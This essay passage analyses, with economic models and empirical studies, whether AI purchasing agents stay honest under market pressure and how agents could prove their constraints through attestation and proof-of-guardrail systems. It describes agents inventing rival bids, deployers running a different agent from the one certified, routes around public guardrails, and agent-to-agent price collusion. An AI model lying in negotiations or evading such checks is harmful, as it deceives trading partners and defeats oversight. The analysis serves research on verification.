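In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at a price of 1, owners offer only cars with a quality below 1. These have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to buyers, who refuse to pay 1. At any price *P* up to 2, the average quality on offer is *P*/2, which is worth only ¾*P* to buyers, so no car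 is sold. At prices above 2, owners offer every car, but the average quality is still only 1, which is worth 1.5 to buyers, so they still refuse to buy.

An honest purchasing agent has a similar problem if sellers can't tell it from a liar, because it bears the full cost of honesty and gets no premium. Its honesty may make sellers slightly more willing to trust purchasing agents in general, but liars benefit from that trust too. Akerlof adds that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives out as well as the victims' losses. Sellers who had given too many discounts in response to invented bids might refuse to negotiate with any agents, even honest ones.

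Sellers currently may not know that a buyer is an agent, let alone which constraints it has. For 23 of the 30 products in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing, and 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Six identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers.

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as ways to deal with hidden quality. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when a brand name is enough. In their model, courts don't enforce promises about quality, and managers don't value honesty for its own sake. A firm that cheats makes a quick profit, but then all its customers find out and stop buying.

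Losing customers is a punishment only if the firm was making more from them than it could make elsewhere. In a perfectly competitive market the price just covers the cost, so firms have nothing to lose and all of them cheat. Customers therefore have to pay a premium for honesty to be worthwhile. If the premium brings in *m* dollars a month, the monthly interest rate is *i* and the one-off gain from cheating is *G*, the firm stays honest roughly when

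*m*/*i* > *G*

At an interest rate of 1% a month, a premium of $100 a month is worth $10,000 today, enough to deter any fraud that would bring in less. But if the firm has a 10% chance of closing each month, it can expect only about $900 in future premiums, even before interest. A firm that doesn't expect to last long therefore has much less reason to protect its reputation.

Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which firm they bought from and that a firm that cheats can't start again under a new name. Both assumptions are especially doubtful for AI agents. A deployer can rename an agent in a minute, so an agent's reputation protects nobody unless it is tied to something harder to replace, such as the deployer or an account with a deposit that a marketplace keeps if it catches the agent lying. Klein and Leffler similarly argue that investments a firm can't recover, such as advertising,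 reassure customers because the firm would lose those investments by cheating.

### The advantage of being unable to cheat

A constraint can also win its owner deals that wouldn't otherwise happen. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), observed that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because nobody would lend to a borrower whom no court could force to repay. Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), similarly argued that someone who would feel too guilty to steal is a better business partner than someone who only calculates the risk of getting caught, so honesty can be profitable. But others must be able to recognise that honesty, and its signs must be hard to fake.

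This reasoning counts against Hendrycks's claim that agents with weaker side-constraints do better, but only where others can see which options an agent has.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested what happens when players can see each other's strategies. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with a partner or keeps them all. Each player's strategy is a short text in plain English, and the dictator's decision may depend on the partner's text. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts and works out which choice the dictator's strategy implies. The test paired each of nine strategies with every other strategy and with itself, in both roles.

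The strategy that always took everything came last. Only the strategy that shared with everyone would share with it, and that strategy came second to last. The winner shared only with partners that would share with it. Conditional sharing gave up little in this game because the payoffs had diminishing returns. A player could share with five more partners without a net loss for every additional partner this led to share in return.

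Glass chose the nine strategies, seven of which were conditional, and the selfish one would have done better in a pool with more unconditional sharers. The more important limitation is that the published text was always the strategy played. Nobody could advertise a generous strategy and play a selfish one, which amounts to setting *q* at 100%. A purchasing agent's deployer, however, can show sellers one prompt and run another.

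Complete openness would also cause problems. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) found in experiments that programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other's code, and it treats this cooperation as collusion. If the agents of two rival sellers could read each other's instructions, they might keep prices high without exchanging messages. A purchasing agent would bargain badly if sellers could read the highest price it would accept. It needs a way to prove that it has an honesty rule without revealing the rest of its prompt.

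### How an agent could prove its constraints

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls such a proof an attestation, a claim that a trading partner can verify without taking the issuer's word for it. Most existing credentials are less useful because, as Otsuka and colleagues explain, they establish who is connecting but not which model or prompt is running. Google's A2A protocol, for example, lets an agent publish a card describing its skills. A digital signature can show who published the card, but nobody has to check that the description is true.

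Several proposals would tie an agent's identity to its contents. Otsuka and colleagues describe one that puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one, so a modified model would no longer match its identity document. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) requires that other organisations be able to check which model and prompt an agent is actually running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that deployers renew an agent's attestation whenever the agent or its model changes, since a company could otherwise certify an honest agent and later replace its prompt.

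*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that relies on a protected area of a computer that even the machine's user can't tamper with. The deployer loads a public program containing a guardrail, which is software that checks what the agent does, and the hardware computes a hash of that program. The deployer then adds its private agent, whose messages must all pass through the guardrail. With each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing hashes of the program and the answer. Anyone can compare these with the public program and the answer they received, without seeing the agent's prompt.

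The system detected every simulated attempt to change the guardrail, the answer or the signed statement. It made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower and needed a server costing $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. That is 18.5 times as much, but running the server continuously adds only about $133 a month. For a company that gives up $5,000 a month by being honest, the cost of proving its honesty would hardly matter.

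The proof's scope matters more. Jin and colleagues warn that the proof shows that a guardrail ran, not that the agent is safe. In their test, the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest deployer can also look for ways around it. A guardrail for purchasing agents could block any mention of a rival bid unless the agent had a quote signed by the rival. But the company could still have an employee phone the seller and lie about a rival bid, since the proof covers only messages that pass through the protected program.

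Few sellers of server parts could judge a guardrail by reading its code. They would rely on an outside evaluator to say which guardrails were good enough, and that evaluator would also have customers to please.

### Checkers compete for customers

New York requires cars to pass an emissions test but leaves the testing to private garages. The state sets the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can by passing cars that ought to fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage can make far more from a regular customer's repairs than from the test.

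Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so roughly one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. Competition increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones. Garages that tested only their own fleets, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby.

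The effect of each rival is small, and competition is only part of the problem. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Enforcement was light by comparison. In 2010, New York revoked the licences of 66 garages and suspended 109, together about 1.5% of the garages in the study.

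The tests had also become harder to fake. The test for older cars measured emissions at the exhaust pipe, whereas the newer test reads the car's computer. Mechanics responded by erasing fault records just before the test or connecting the equipment to a clean car of the same model. A deployer could similarly show a certifier an honest agent and then deploy a different one. Attestation would make this much harder, because the deployed agent's hash would have to match that of the agent the certifier tested.

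Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. Companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings and want high ones, while the investors who use them want accurate ones. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch's share had grown more with those where it had grown less.

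In industries where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and Standard & Poor's ratings were worse at predicting which companies would default. In one estimate, companies with low, "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large. Accounting figures predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew most, which makes it less likely that defaults there were simply harder to predict.

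Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had given rating agencies a reason to be accurate, as Klein and Leffler's theory would predict. They don't claim this happens everywhere, and they cite a study that found ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market. Competition also seems to weaken the temptation to inflate ratings of government debt, according to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*. It seems to help among stock analysts too, and Becker and Milbourn point out that investors pay for analysts' work indirectly and soon learn whether the forecasts were right.

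Companies that certify AI agents could easily end up more like bond raters than stock analysts. Deployers or developers would pay them, as Anthropic paid the firm that tested its agents against OpenAI's, and a certificate that an agent won't cause rare disasters might be wrong for years before anyone noticed. A marketplace could avoid part of this problem by choosing the certifier itself and paying it from a fee on every sale. Certifiers would then have no reason to please a particular deployer, just as a port inspector loses no income by detaining a ship. The marketplace would still have to put its sellers' interests ahead of keeping its largest buyers.

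### How strong is market selection?

Agents that earn more under the formula don't always displace those that earn less. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), Chad Syverson reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity ranking makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. If plants can survive with a handicap that large, an agent might survive for a long time with an approval rule that costs it 1%.

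In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson studied plants that made nearly identical products, such as concrete and sugar. They found that the market selects for profit, and that differences in demand for a plant's products affected survival more than differences in efficiency did. An agent with loyal customers could likewise survive with an expensive safeguard.

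This protection is unlikely to last for AI agents. A deployer can copy a better agent immediately, whereas factories are expensive to build and it can be hard to find out why a competitor's works better. Agents are also easier to compare. Suppose the amount saved typically varies by 20% from deal to deal. A company would need about 6,300 deals with each of two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference in their average savings. Ten agents making 100 purchases a month each would take about a year to provide the data. A platform that handled a million similar deals a day would take under 20 minutes.

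Selection will therefore probably be strongest on large platforms with standard tasks, and weakest in small companies whose agents do unusual work. Among New York's garages, selection was stronger in crowded areas, where Bennett and colleagues found that competition mainly reduced the number of strict testers.

### A small number of developers

Deployers can select only among the models developers offer. If all three leading model families refuse to invent rival bids, a company may have to accept an honest agent even though a dishonest one would save it more money. Market concentration also leaves developers with larger profits to lose. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, that gives them more reason to protect their reputations, at least against failures that customers would discover.

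This condition may last for the most advanced models, which very few companies can afford to build. It is less likely to last for simple jobs, such as haggling over server parts, which don't require the best model available. Anyone can retrain a model whose developer has published its weights. Switching models is also becoming easy. Nine of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined let the user choose between models from different providers, so customers could leave a developer whose model is stricter without replacing the rest of the product.

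### When cheating becomes common

The formula treats all its terms as fixed, but they can change as more agents cheat. Suppose a lie about a rival bid gains $10 a deal when every agent is honest, $5 when half are, and nothing when none are. If the visible premium and the expected penalty total $4, lying spreads when more than 40% of agents are honest, and honesty spreads when fewer are. The population then settles at 40% honest agents instead of losing the constraint completely. Frank expected something similar among people. When nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking and cheats do well, until there are enough cheats to make checking worthwhile again.

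Enforcement can push the other way. In a hypothetical market, investigators can prove 20 breaches a month, each proven breach costs the deployer $100, and the constraint costs $5 a deal and earns no premium. With 200 breaches a month, the chance of detection is 10% and the expected penalty is $10, which is more than the constraint costs. With 1,000 breaches, the chance falls to 2% and the expected penalty to $2, so cheating becomes profitable. The penalty and the cost of the constraint are equal at 400 breaches. A market that starts out honest could therefore stay honest, while an otherwise identical one that starts with many cheats could get steadily worse. Strictness can also become more expensive as rivals relax, since a New York driver whose car would fail inspection loses little by leaving a strict garage if there is a lenient one across the road.

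These effects will last as long as agents bargain with people or with each other, but their direction depends on what the victims know. Suppose a purchasing agent has a genuine rival bid for ten of its 100 monthly purchases, and each bid would get the agent a $1,000 discount if the seller believed it. While sellers believe everyone, an agent gains nothing by proving its honesty, and a liar saves $5,000 a month more than an honest agent. Once sellers ignore bids without proof, lying saves nothing and the ability to prove a bid is worth $10,000 a month. But sellers have no reason to start asking for proof if they never find out that agents have lied to them.
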